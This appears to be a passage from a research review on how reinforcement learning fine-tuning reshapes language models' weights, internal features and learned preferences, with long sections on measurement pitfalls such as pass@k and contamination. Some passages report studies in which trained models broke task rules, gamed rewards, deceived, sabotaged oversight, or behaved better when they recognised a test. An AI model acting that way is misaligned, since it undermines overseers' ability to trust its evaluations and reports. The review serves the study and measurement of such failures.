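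Transfer to other tasks is more relevant to broader conduct. When Shen gave the resource tasks a different setting and new tools, training on the task reward again increased violations. Shen also tested models trained with and without a penalty for breaking rules on 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained without it, and both completed all the work. These results show that rule-breaking and rule-following can spread between workflows, but they don't show that the model became generally good or bad, because Shen did not test for malice or for deception in unrelated conversations.

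### Training length and the starting model

The most detailed evidence about training length comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the largest instruction-tuned models in the set, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both random seeds. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint that showed no significant difference. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that training for too long causes the misalignment and that developers can often avoid it by stopping earlier.

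"Too long" is relative here, since the last safe checkpoint for DeepSeek-V3.1 came after 8 of 40 steps. A model may also have been affected even if the difference was not significant.

Early stopping may be less useful in RL than in SFT. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misalignment rose alongside cheating, with no obvious interval in which the model had learned only one of them. GRPO also stops updating the model once every answer earns the same reward, so longer training does not keep strengthening the behaviour as it does in SFT. The bad-advice experiment is less clear on this point, since its graders gave a different kind of reward and misalignment kept increasing over training.

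Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also studied only SFT. In most of their runs, lower training loss went with greater misalignment. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, but found no solution that fitted the training data equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was easier to reach than misalignment confined to the training subject. If so, training favours the broad solution, which is an inductive bias in the strict sense.

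The starting model explains some of the variation in results between test questions. On the two larger question sets, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.30 between the harmlessness of a pretrained model's answers and the harmlessness of the misaligned model's answers, which is about 9% of the variance. Internal activations recorded before fine-tuning, while the model read the questions, predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in later alignment scores. In both cases at least half of the variance is unexplained, so the training data could still matter a good deal.

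### Selecting a character or building a strategy

Many of these findings fit the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe it, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding bad advice would then favour characters who give bad advice, and the model would also take on their other traits. The "Alice" and "Bob" experiment, in which rewarding correct answers also strengthened refusals, is a simple version of this process.

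On a different view, strong RL can build strategies that do not belong to any character from pretraining. A model might learn that extra requests or altered test reports pay, without becoming malicious in any recognizable way. The two views make different predictions:

| Question | If RL selects a character | If RL builds a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| What should spread? | Traits that go together in people or fictional characters, even if they never earned reward | Methods that worked in training, to tasks where they also pay |
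| Should it matter if the prompt permits cheating? | Yes, because permission changes what cheating implies about the character | Little, if the same actions earn the same reward |
| Should the behaviour appear before RL? | Yes, at least occasionally, among the starting model's samples | Not necessarily, because it can develop through many small changes |
| What should longer RL do? | Strengthen a familiar character | Produce methods that are increasingly unlike anything in the starting model |

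Inoculation prompting is good evidence that training selects a character, since a few words about permission changed how the model behaved elsewhere. The persona names in o3-mini's reasoning also fit this account, although they came from training that rewarded bad advice directly. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. A character that only cheats and hides its cheating would explain this result, but so would a learned strategy. If any combination of traits can count as a character, the persona account predicts very little.

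Zhang and colleagues raise a related criticism, that the persona framework may describe high-level correlations without explaining the mechanism. They consider another possible explanation, catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites earlier safety training. Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that helpful-only models that had never received safety training also became misaligned.

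Shen's results offer some support for the idea that RL can build a new strategy. The model broke rules to complete more work, and violations appeared on tasks where the starting model had shown none. However, in one such comparison the starting model made only 36 attempts across nine tasks, and zero violations in 36 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. RL may therefore have amplified a rare behaviour that already existed. To show that a strategy was new, researchers would need many more samples from the starting model, and even then they might miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts.

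The experiments are also short compared with the training that the second view is about. Jose and Stastny used 24 steps and Zhang used 400, on models that could already write the relevant programs. RL has little time to build anything complicated in such short runs, so their evidence for selection may not apply to the much longer runs that AI companies use.

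## Changes in weights and internal features

Behavioural tests don't show whether RL strengthened something the starting model already had or built something new. Comparing the weights before and after training and examining the network's intermediate computations might help to answer this, but these measurements are difficult to connect to behaviour.

### Sparse updates and rounding

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning. RL, which they define to include DPO and similar methods, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights changed by RL were spread across nearly all layers. When they repeated one RL run but updated only the weights it had changed, the new model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared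 with 69.8% for the original run.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found sparse updates, but traced them to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

For example, bfloat16 keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one, so the values it can store for a weight near 0.02 are about 0.000122 apart. A change smaller than half that gap, 0.000061, rounds back to the old value. With a typical RL learning rate of 0.000001, one training step moves the weight by roughly 0.000001, about 61 times too small to change the stored value.

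In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation. They replaced the tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used with a stricter test, because the tolerance counts some small weights as unchanged when their stored values differ. Under the stricter test, RL still left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

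They argue that small steps can add up because the training software accumulates updates in float32. In one of their runs, which made 1,280 updates, a weight that moved in the same direction every time could have changed by about 0.00128, or 21 times the rounding threshold in the example. The weights that stayed the same must therefore have received updates that largely cancelled out, and something must determine which weights those are.

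The source of the training text seems to matter here, as it did for forgetting. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. So even the apparent sparsity is not specific to RL. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the share of unchanged weights only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

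### Which directions RL avoids

Zhu and colleagues compared which weights had changed in five RL checkpoints that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one middle block, they divided the number of weights that two runs had both changed by the number that either had changed. The average was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the runs had changed weights independently.

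They then used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each pattern maps one direction in the layer's input, $v_i$, to one direction in its output, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The strongest patterns are the principal directions. RL rotated these directions very little and left their strengths almost unchanged, whereas SFT altered both substantially. The "principal weights" are the largest entries in a reconstruction of the weight matrix from the strongest patterns. RL changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict.

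Part of this may follow from the size of the updates. A standard theorem that Zhu and colleagues use limits the rotation of the top $k$ directions:

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}},$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $\Theta$ the largest angle of rotation. A small update can rotate the top directions only slightly, whichever way it points. One of their comparisons uses the Qwen3-14B models of Huan and colleagues, whose SFT run had a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL run. To show that RL avoids the principal directions, they would need to compare its updates with SFT updates or random changes of the same size.

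Rounding could also partly explain why RL tends not to change principal weights. The larger a weight is, the larger an update must be to change its bfloat16 value, and principal weights tend to be large. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed small weights more often than chance would predict, which they attributed to tiny updates being able to change small weights more easily.

A more direct test was to restrict RL to part of the network and see how well it learned. These are average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

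| Weights that RL could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The order fits their theory, but the selection based on that theory beat a random one of the same size by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. They don't report repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of the gap.

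Their most convincing experiment changed the weights without changing the model's outputs. In selected attention layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated one matrix and applied a matching rotation to the next, so that the rotations cancelled. They then ran RL and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the rotated layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is good causal evidence that the starting weights determine where RL makes its changes. But the rotated and original models behaved identically before RL, so the location of the changes depends on how the weights encode a behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

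### One direction in each matrix

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) decomposed the update, $\Delta W$, instead of the original weights. For each matrix, they kept only the strongest pattern, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the starting model. On average, the resulting models kept 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. SFT and distillation (training on another model's outputs) needed many more patterns.

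The abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the performance gains, but the experiments report the reconstructed model's accuracy as a fraction of the RL-trained model's accuracy. If RL raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the reconstructed model scores 79.2%, that fraction is 99%, but only 96% of the gain is recovered. Recovering that much with one pattern per matrix would still be striking.

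This result is compatible with the findings of Mukherjee and colleagues, who reported that RL updates have 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank, and of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also found full rank. Rank counts every pattern with a strength above zero, however weak. An update with one strong pattern and a thousand faint ones has nearly full rank, but the strong one may still account for most of its effect. The result is also compatible with the claim that RL avoids principal directions, because the strongest direction of an update can differ from the strongest directions of the weights it changes.

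Cai and colleagues also report that the strongest pattern moves almost in a straight line during training. They used the first 40% of a run to predict its end point. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the predicted model averaged 53.31 on six benchmarks, compared with 53.38 for the fully trained model and 46.30 for the model at the 40% mark. With two other algorithms, the prediction fell about two points short.

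These tests show that a simple part of the update accounts for most of the improvement on reasoning benchmarks. The discarded part could still affect how the model handles a misleading cue or a harmful request, which these benchmarks don't measure.

### Matching features between models

Weights are hard to interpret, so other researchers compare features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something recognizable in the text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on a larger model's solutions. They used a sparse crosscoder to compare the models' features.

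A crosscoder is a small network that reads the activations of two models on the same text. It translates them into one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)} a^{(i)} + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^{(i)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} f + b^{(i)}.$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the activation in the middle layer of model $i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Because both reconstructions use the same list, the size of a feature's decoding weights in each model indicates how much that model uses it. If the sizes are $d_0$ in the starting model and $d_1$ in the fine-tuned one, the feature's score is

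$$\frac{d_1}{d_0 + d_1}.$$

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, and one found only in the fine-tuned model scores 1.

Most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training, but SFT produced many features above 0.8 and RL produced very few. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This pattern is consistent with RL reusing what the starting model already had. One would also expect it from a smaller update, since the learning rate for SFT was again 50 times higher.

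The claim about how features develop is weaker. Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each run, trained a crosscoder for each, and compared the 50 features most specific to the fine-tuned model. With SFT, many of the same features appeared at every checkpoint. With RL, neighbouring checkpoints shared almost none of these features until late in training. They interpret the RL result as a gradual, continuing reorganization.

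However, the paper notes elsewhere that each crosscoder learns its own list of features, so feature 2026 in one need not correspond to feature 2026 in another. It doesn't explain how it solved this problem for the five checkpoints. Also, if RL creates hardly any specific features, the top 50 may differ so little from the rest that small errors change the ranking.

### Disabling and amplifying features

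These findings are correlations between a training method and a pattern of features. To test whether the features play a causal role, Shi and colleagues took five benchmarks outside mathematics and selected the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the starting model did not. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model just before it answered, and kept those that stood out on all five benchmarks. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one.

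They then set these features to zero in the RL models and to a fixed high value in the starting models. They tested both changes on the selected questions and on questions chosen the same way from two other benchmarks, LogiQA and PIQA. Each table cell lists the figure for the 4-billion-parameter model first, then the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Answer options | RL model: correct answers lost | Starting model: wrong answers corrected |
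|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 46.2%, 21.9% | 36.3%, 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 43.9%, 24.4% | 36.0%, 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 4 or 5 | 21.2%, 23.8% | 21.2%, 14.3% |
| SciQ | 4 | 14.0%, 44.4% | 38.0%, 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Usually 4 | 33.3%, 20.0% | 33.3%, 40.0% |
| LogiQA | 4 | 24.5%, 24.0% | 23.3%, 24.0% |
| PIQA | 2 | 17.6%, 11.8% | 28.2%, 32.9% |

The interventions clearly affect the models' answers, but it is doubtful that they isolate the cause of generalization. The selected questions were all ones that the RL model had answered correctly and the starting model had answered wrongly, so the RL model's score could only fall and the starting model's could only rise. Almost any disturbance would therefore seem to support the causal claim.

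If amplifying the features only made the starting model guess at random, it would get about 25% of the four-option questions right and 50% of the two-option ones. The gains on LogiQA are no larger than this, and those on PIQA are well below it. The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge exceed chance, so the features may carry some useful information. Good controls would be to amplify the same number of randomly chosen features and to include questions that the starting model already answered correctly, but Shi and colleagues report neither.

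*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (ICLR 2026) used a technique based on edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between a network's components contributes to its output. On mathematics problems, online RL made activity along these connections stronger on average and spread it more widely, while DPO had much weaker or inconsistent effects. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that DPO produced the same small rotations and avoidance of principal weights as online RL. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that similar patterns of weight change can accompany different changes in internal activity.

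### From a small change to a changed preference

Small, orderly changes to the weights can still change a model's preferences substantially. The earlier refund model illustrates this. Suppose it decides by adding a number for the receipt to a number for politeness. The receipt contributes 50 if present and −50 if absent, and politeness contributes 52 or −52 in the same way. The probability of a refund is $\sigma$ of the total, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward model.

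In the training letters, the two features always agree, so the total is 102 or −102 and the model is almost certain of its answer. For a rude letter with a receipt, the total is −2, and the probability of a refund is 12%. Suppose fine-tuning raises the receipt's weight by 8%, from 50 to 54. The training totals become 106 and −106, so the model's answers, reward and KL divergence on the training letters barely change. But the total for the rude letter with a receipt becomes +2, which reverses the model's preference and raises the probability of a refund to 88%.

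Shenfeld and colleagues found that models can lose old abilities after small weight changes and keep them after large ones. The extreme case is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which matching rotations changed whole weight matrices but left every answer the same.

Researchers would learn more about preferences from internal measurements if they chose features by their effect on a conflict test instead of on benchmark accuracy. The work on persona features came closer by linking internal features to misaligned behavior. For the refund model, researchers would look for the features that separate receipts from politeness, then check whether RL had changed how much those features influence the answer.

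## How to tell a changed preference from a better score

Suppose the refund model follows the receipt rule on more of the conflict letters after RL than before. RL may have made the model rely more on receipts and less on politeness, or it may have made the model better at recognizing a receipt, for instance when a customer pastes in an order number without explanation. The conflict test alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

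### Knowing a rule and preferring it

An invented example shows how much a change in score can differ from a change in preference. Let $c$ be the probability that the model can apply the target rule to a letter, and $q$ the probability that it follows the rule when it can. Otherwise it follows the spurious rule, politeness. Its score on the conflict test is $S = cq$.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
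| Can apply the receipt rule ($c$) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Follows the rule when able to ($q$) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Conflict-test score ($S$) | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The score rises by 12 points, although the model has become less inclined to use a receipt it recognizes.

A further test recovers $c$. The shop writes letters in a neutral tone, half of them with receipts, so that politeness gives no guidance. A model that can't apply the receipt rule has to guess, and it guesses right half the time. Its accuracy is $a = c + (1-c)/2$, which gives

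$$c = 2a - 1, \qquad q = \frac{S}{2a-1}.$$

In the example, accuracy on the neutral letters rises from 80% to 97.5%, and the formula returns the values of $q$ in the table.

This calculation assumes that receipts are as easy to recognize in neutral letters as in conflict letters, that the model guesses evenly on the neutral ones, and that it uses no third rule. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the model always falls back on politeness when it misses a receipt. If it guessed on the conflict letters where it missed the receipt, the score would be $cq + (1-c)/2$, and the same observed results would imply that $q$ rose from 0.42 to 0.57. To check this assumption, the shop could black out the part of each letter that shows whether there is a receipt, and see whether the answers follow the tone or split evenly.

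The estimate of $q$ is also noisier than the score. With 400 letters of each kind, the fall from 0.75 to 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it would be only just distinguishable from chance.

The opposite mistake is to read a changed habit as new knowledge. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) compares models on factual questions they could leave unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, and an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%). A model trained with SFT on another model's reasoning left only 76 unanswered, so answering more often isn't specific to RL.

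### Sharper outputs

RL often makes a model's outputs less varied, which can change a preference score even if the model still favours the same rule. Suppose the refund model follows the receipt rule with probability 0.60 on every conflict letter. If RL cubes the odds, the probability rises to 0.77. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, to a third of its value would have the same effect without any training. Researchers should therefore test both models at several temperatures and, when the answer is a single word, report the probabilities themselves. They can also count the letters on which each rule's answer is the more probable one, since that count doesn't depend on temperature.

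For longer answers, the usual check is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model produces $m$ correct answers in $n$ samples, the standard estimate for a problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how many problems models could solve within $k$ attempts before and after RLVR, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, the starting model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could. Yue and colleagues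 concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not give it new ones.

They also raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so a uniform loss of randomness can't account for the whole gap. A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives no reason to expect that drop, so relying on the penalty to preserve variety in a real run is risky.

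A newer example is *What Broke & Why* (2026), in which RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test was one year's two AIME exams, which have 30 problems in total, the drop is a single problem.

### Whether RL adds new solutions

The starting model may reach some correct answers by guessing, since a few hundred attempts at a problem with a whole-number answer will sometimes hit it by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than its starting model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts $k$ up to 1,024. The advantage was less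 clear on two easier sets and absent on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 (leaving out one ambiguous case) and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they show that the starting model's successes were not all luck. Wen and colleagues judged far more solutions, but they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. That model might favour reasoning written in the style of an RL-trained model, although they ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. A program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on programming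 problems.

Another objection is that most of these RL runs were too short. According to Tu and colleagues' summary, ProRL, which trains for much longer with a KL penalty and periodic resets, produced solutions that sampling from the starting model did not reach, and its gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL's developers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. But "did not reach" depends on the number of samples. A model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. Even random text would eventually contain a correct solution given enough samples, as Yue and colleagues point out, so it is more useful to ask whether RL makes a solution practical to find.

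A drop in pass@k can also hide real gains, because it combines the problems a model gained with those it lost. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. On two harder benchmarks, continuing training from the fifth pass over the data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss and left pass@1 almost as high.

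When updates were restricted to problems on which all eight sampled answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that RL can extend what a model can solve. But in those updates every sampled answer has a negative reward, so training only makes answers the model already gives less likely. This could raise pass@256 by making the outputs more varied, without the model learning any new method.

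Reporting the problems separately is still clearly better than reporting a single curve. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) sorts them into those solved by both models, only the starting model, only the RL-trained model, or neither. Some movement between these groups is noise. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of producing no correct answer in 256 attempts, so it may look newly solved or newly lost when its success rate has not changed.

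A selection effect can also make the trained model appear to have lost some problems, even if it is identical to the starting model. This happens when researchers pick problems that the starting model happened to solve, then draw new samples only from the trained model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) avoids this by using one set of samples from the starting model to classify problems and another to evaluate that model. Across three seeds, GRPO lost problems that the starting model solved rarely but could still solve with repeated sampling. Zhou's explanation is that correct answers to these problems seldom appear in a group of samples, like answer D in the four-answer example, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same network.

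Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, analyses how those easier problems can do damage. In an invented example of this kind, algebra is the only way to solve 80% of the problems, geometry is the only way to solve the other 20%, and each method always works where it applies. The starting model tries algebra 60% of the time, whatever the problem. If RL raises that to 95%, pass@1 goes from

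$$0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.56 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77,$$

while pass@16 falls from almost 100% to 91%. The model has neither learned nor forgotten a method. It has changed how often it chooses each one, and the reward explains why.

Liu proves that a gain in pass@1 must lower success on some problem if each method is the only one that can solve certain problems. The theorem does not support the broader conclusion that RL cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve, because the proof assumes a fixed list of methods with fixed success rates. This rules out the possibility that RL improves a method or creates a new one. Liu also shows that the loss disappears if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem.

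There is good evidence for the pass@k crossover in ordinary RLVR runs, but not for the claim that RL never adds solutions. Neither would show whether RL changed a model's inductive bias. Two models could have identical pass@k curves on refund letters and still follow different rules when a rude customer encloses a receipt, because pass@k measures only whether answers are correct, not why the model gave them. Pass@k is useful here as a check for sharpening.

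### Length, budgets and memorized tests

RL-trained models often write longer reasoning, which may help them apply a difficult rule without making them favour it. Wen and colleagues suggest that RL lengthens answers because longer reasoning is more often correct. A fair comparison would plot each model's conflict score and its score on the neutral letters against its token limit. A tight limit puts a model that has learned to reason at length at a disadvantage, so the comparison should also include results without one.

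Scores are also sensitive to how researchers run the test. Tu and colleagues reran published RL-trained models with the same prompts, answer checker and sampling settings, averaging 32 single attempts at each problem:

| Model | Test | Published score | Score in the common setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.70 | 30.94 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.33 | 31.46 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.60 | 66.46 |
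| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.00 | 51.56 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Minerva | 47.98 | 39.27 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.29 | 85.70 |

The differences go in both directions. They are between two measurements of the same RL-trained model, so they don't show how much RL improved it, but some are as large as the gains researchers have attributed to RL. Researchers should give the starting model the same number of attempts, token limit and settings as the trained one. They should also look at which answers the checker accepts. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the starting model's scores rose on every benchmark, so some of its apparent errors were only in how it presented the answer.

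A model can also score well because its training data contained the test problems, which is called contamination. Tu and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' truncated-problem test, this time showing the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B again solved over half of the MATH-500 problems (58.0%) but none from AIME 2025, and a Llama model solved almost none from either set. AIME is much harder, which may explain part of the gap between Qwen's two scores. But on factual questions outside mathematics, Qwen reproduced the missing text exactly in 12.5% of cases and Llama in 19.9%, so Qwen is not simply better at completing questions. The best protection for a conflict test is to generate new inputs after the model's training cutoff and to keep a set that nobody uses for tuning.

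### Seeds, missing runs and recognized tests

Tu and colleagues report that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by three to five points, and they ask for at least three seeds. Even three can be too few to rank reward designs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), one design came last with all three seeds, but the order of the other two depended on the seed. A single run can be very misleading. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues trained from one checkpoint 16 times with random rewards. The best run raised accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points.

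Discarding runs can bias the average too. Cruz and colleagues dropped runs that did not meet their convergence criterion, and a run can fail such a criterion because of the rule it learned. Researchers should set the criterion before training, report how many runs they dropped for each method, and repeat the analysis with every run included.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In another invented example, a model behaves well in 95% of conversations that it recognizes as tests and in 70% of all others. If RL raises the share of test conversations it recognizes from 20% to 80%, its score goes from

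$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.70 = 0.75 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90,$$

although its conduct with real users is unchanged. This is a particular problem for studies of broad conduct, whose scenarios can be quite theatrical. It could affect the refund test as well, since a letter that combines extreme rudeness with a perfect receipt may look artificial.

To check whether a model scores better because it recognises tests, researchers can build each test in two versions, one obviously artificial and one adapted from real use, and compare the gap in scores before and after RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding beneficial traits raised scores less on tests built from real user data. Test recognition would produce this pattern, but those tests also differed in content. Researchers can also ask the model to sort test prompts from real ones. A model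 that succeeds can tell them apart, but this doesn't show that recognising tests changed its behaviour. A model that denies noticing a test may still have noticed it.

### Matching on accuracy or on distance

A comparison of RL with SFT also needs a rule for choosing which checkpoints to compare. Suppose researchers train copies of a model on mathematics and then fine-tune each copy on the ambiguous refund letters. They measure each copy's KL divergence from the starting model after the mathematics training, and how often it follows the receipt rule after the fine-tuning.

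| Checkpoint | Accuracy in mathematics | KL from the starting model | Later follows the receipt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 80% | 1 nat | 60% |
| SFT, full run | 80% | 3 nats | 45% |
| SFT, stopped early | 65% | 1 nat | 60% |

The two methods differ by 15 points at equal accuracy but not at all at equal distance. A developer who needs 80% accuracy cares about the comparison at equal accuracy, because it includes all the effects of reaching that level with each method, such as a larger shift in the outputs. A researcher who wants to know whether RL has an effect beyond making a smaller change needs the comparison at equal distance. Even then, the SFT model that stopped early has learned less mathematics, which might explain its result. Comparing several checkpoints from each run is therefore better than relying on one matched pair.

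Two models at equal distance can also have changed in different ways. The divergence depends on the prompts and on its direction, so researchers should measure it in both directions, on both the mathematics problems and the refund letters. The total for a whole answer grows with its length, so a per-token figure is also useful. A checkpoint from early in an SFT run may be unrepresentative. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, accuracy on several tasks fell sharply at first and recovered with more training. Researchers can also compare models trained with equal compute, which helps in deciding how to spend a budget but usually leaves both accuracy and distance unequal.

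### Retraining the checkpoints

The most direct test of whether RL changes how a model learns is to teach the same ambiguous task to checkpoints from before and after RL. Mao and colleagues ran a similar test. Two checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, had the same 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic, but with the same RL and correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. In a further experiment, they took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from just after it, and trained both on exactly the same stored answers and random rewards. The later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. Models with the same score can therefore respond very differently to further training. But these checkpoints differed in their pretraining, not in RL, and the experiments measured accuracy rather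 than which of two rules a model learned.

A version for RL would start with one model and produce five kinds of checkpoint:

| Arm | Training on mathematics | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | The bias before fine-tuning |
| SFT on a teacher's answers | Correct answers from a stronger model | The effect of ordinary SFT |
| SFT on the model's own answers | Correct answers sampled from the starting model | The source of the text |
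| RL | Newly sampled answers, scored by a checker | The effect of RL |
| RL with random reward | Newly sampled answers, scored at random | Changes that need no information about correctness |

The researchers would then fine-tune every checkpoint on the same ambiguous examples, in the same order and with the same settings. This stage should use supervised labels, because under RL each model would generate its own training data. To repeat the test with RL, the researchers would store one set of answers for all the arms, as Mao and colleagues did. They would use about 20 pairs of rules, as in the RoBERTa experiments, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd pair. The mathematics training should contain none of the cues.

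All five arms have to match in their ability to learn and apply each rule alone, because no choice of checkpoint can make the untrained model as good at mathematics as the others. The researchers would train separate copies of every checkpoint on each rule without the competing cue, and keep only the pairs of rules on which every arm scores close to 100%. With $c$ near 1 in every arm, the conflict score is close to $q$. The researchers would also match the trained arms on mathematics accuracy in one analysis and on KL divergence in another, although the random-reward arm may never reach the required accuracy.

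Another control is to give every checkpoint the conflict test before the ambiguous training. If RL had already made the model answer by tone, a preference for tone after that training might only be the earlier behavior persisting. Checkpoints may also learn at different speeds, so they should be compared twice, once after an equal number of steps and once at an equal loss on the ambiguous examples.

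The main outcome would be the share of conflict inputs on which the model follows the target rule, averaged over the pairs. To measure how strong the bias is, the researchers would repeat the training with 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% counterexamples and record the smallest share at which the model in each arm switches rules.

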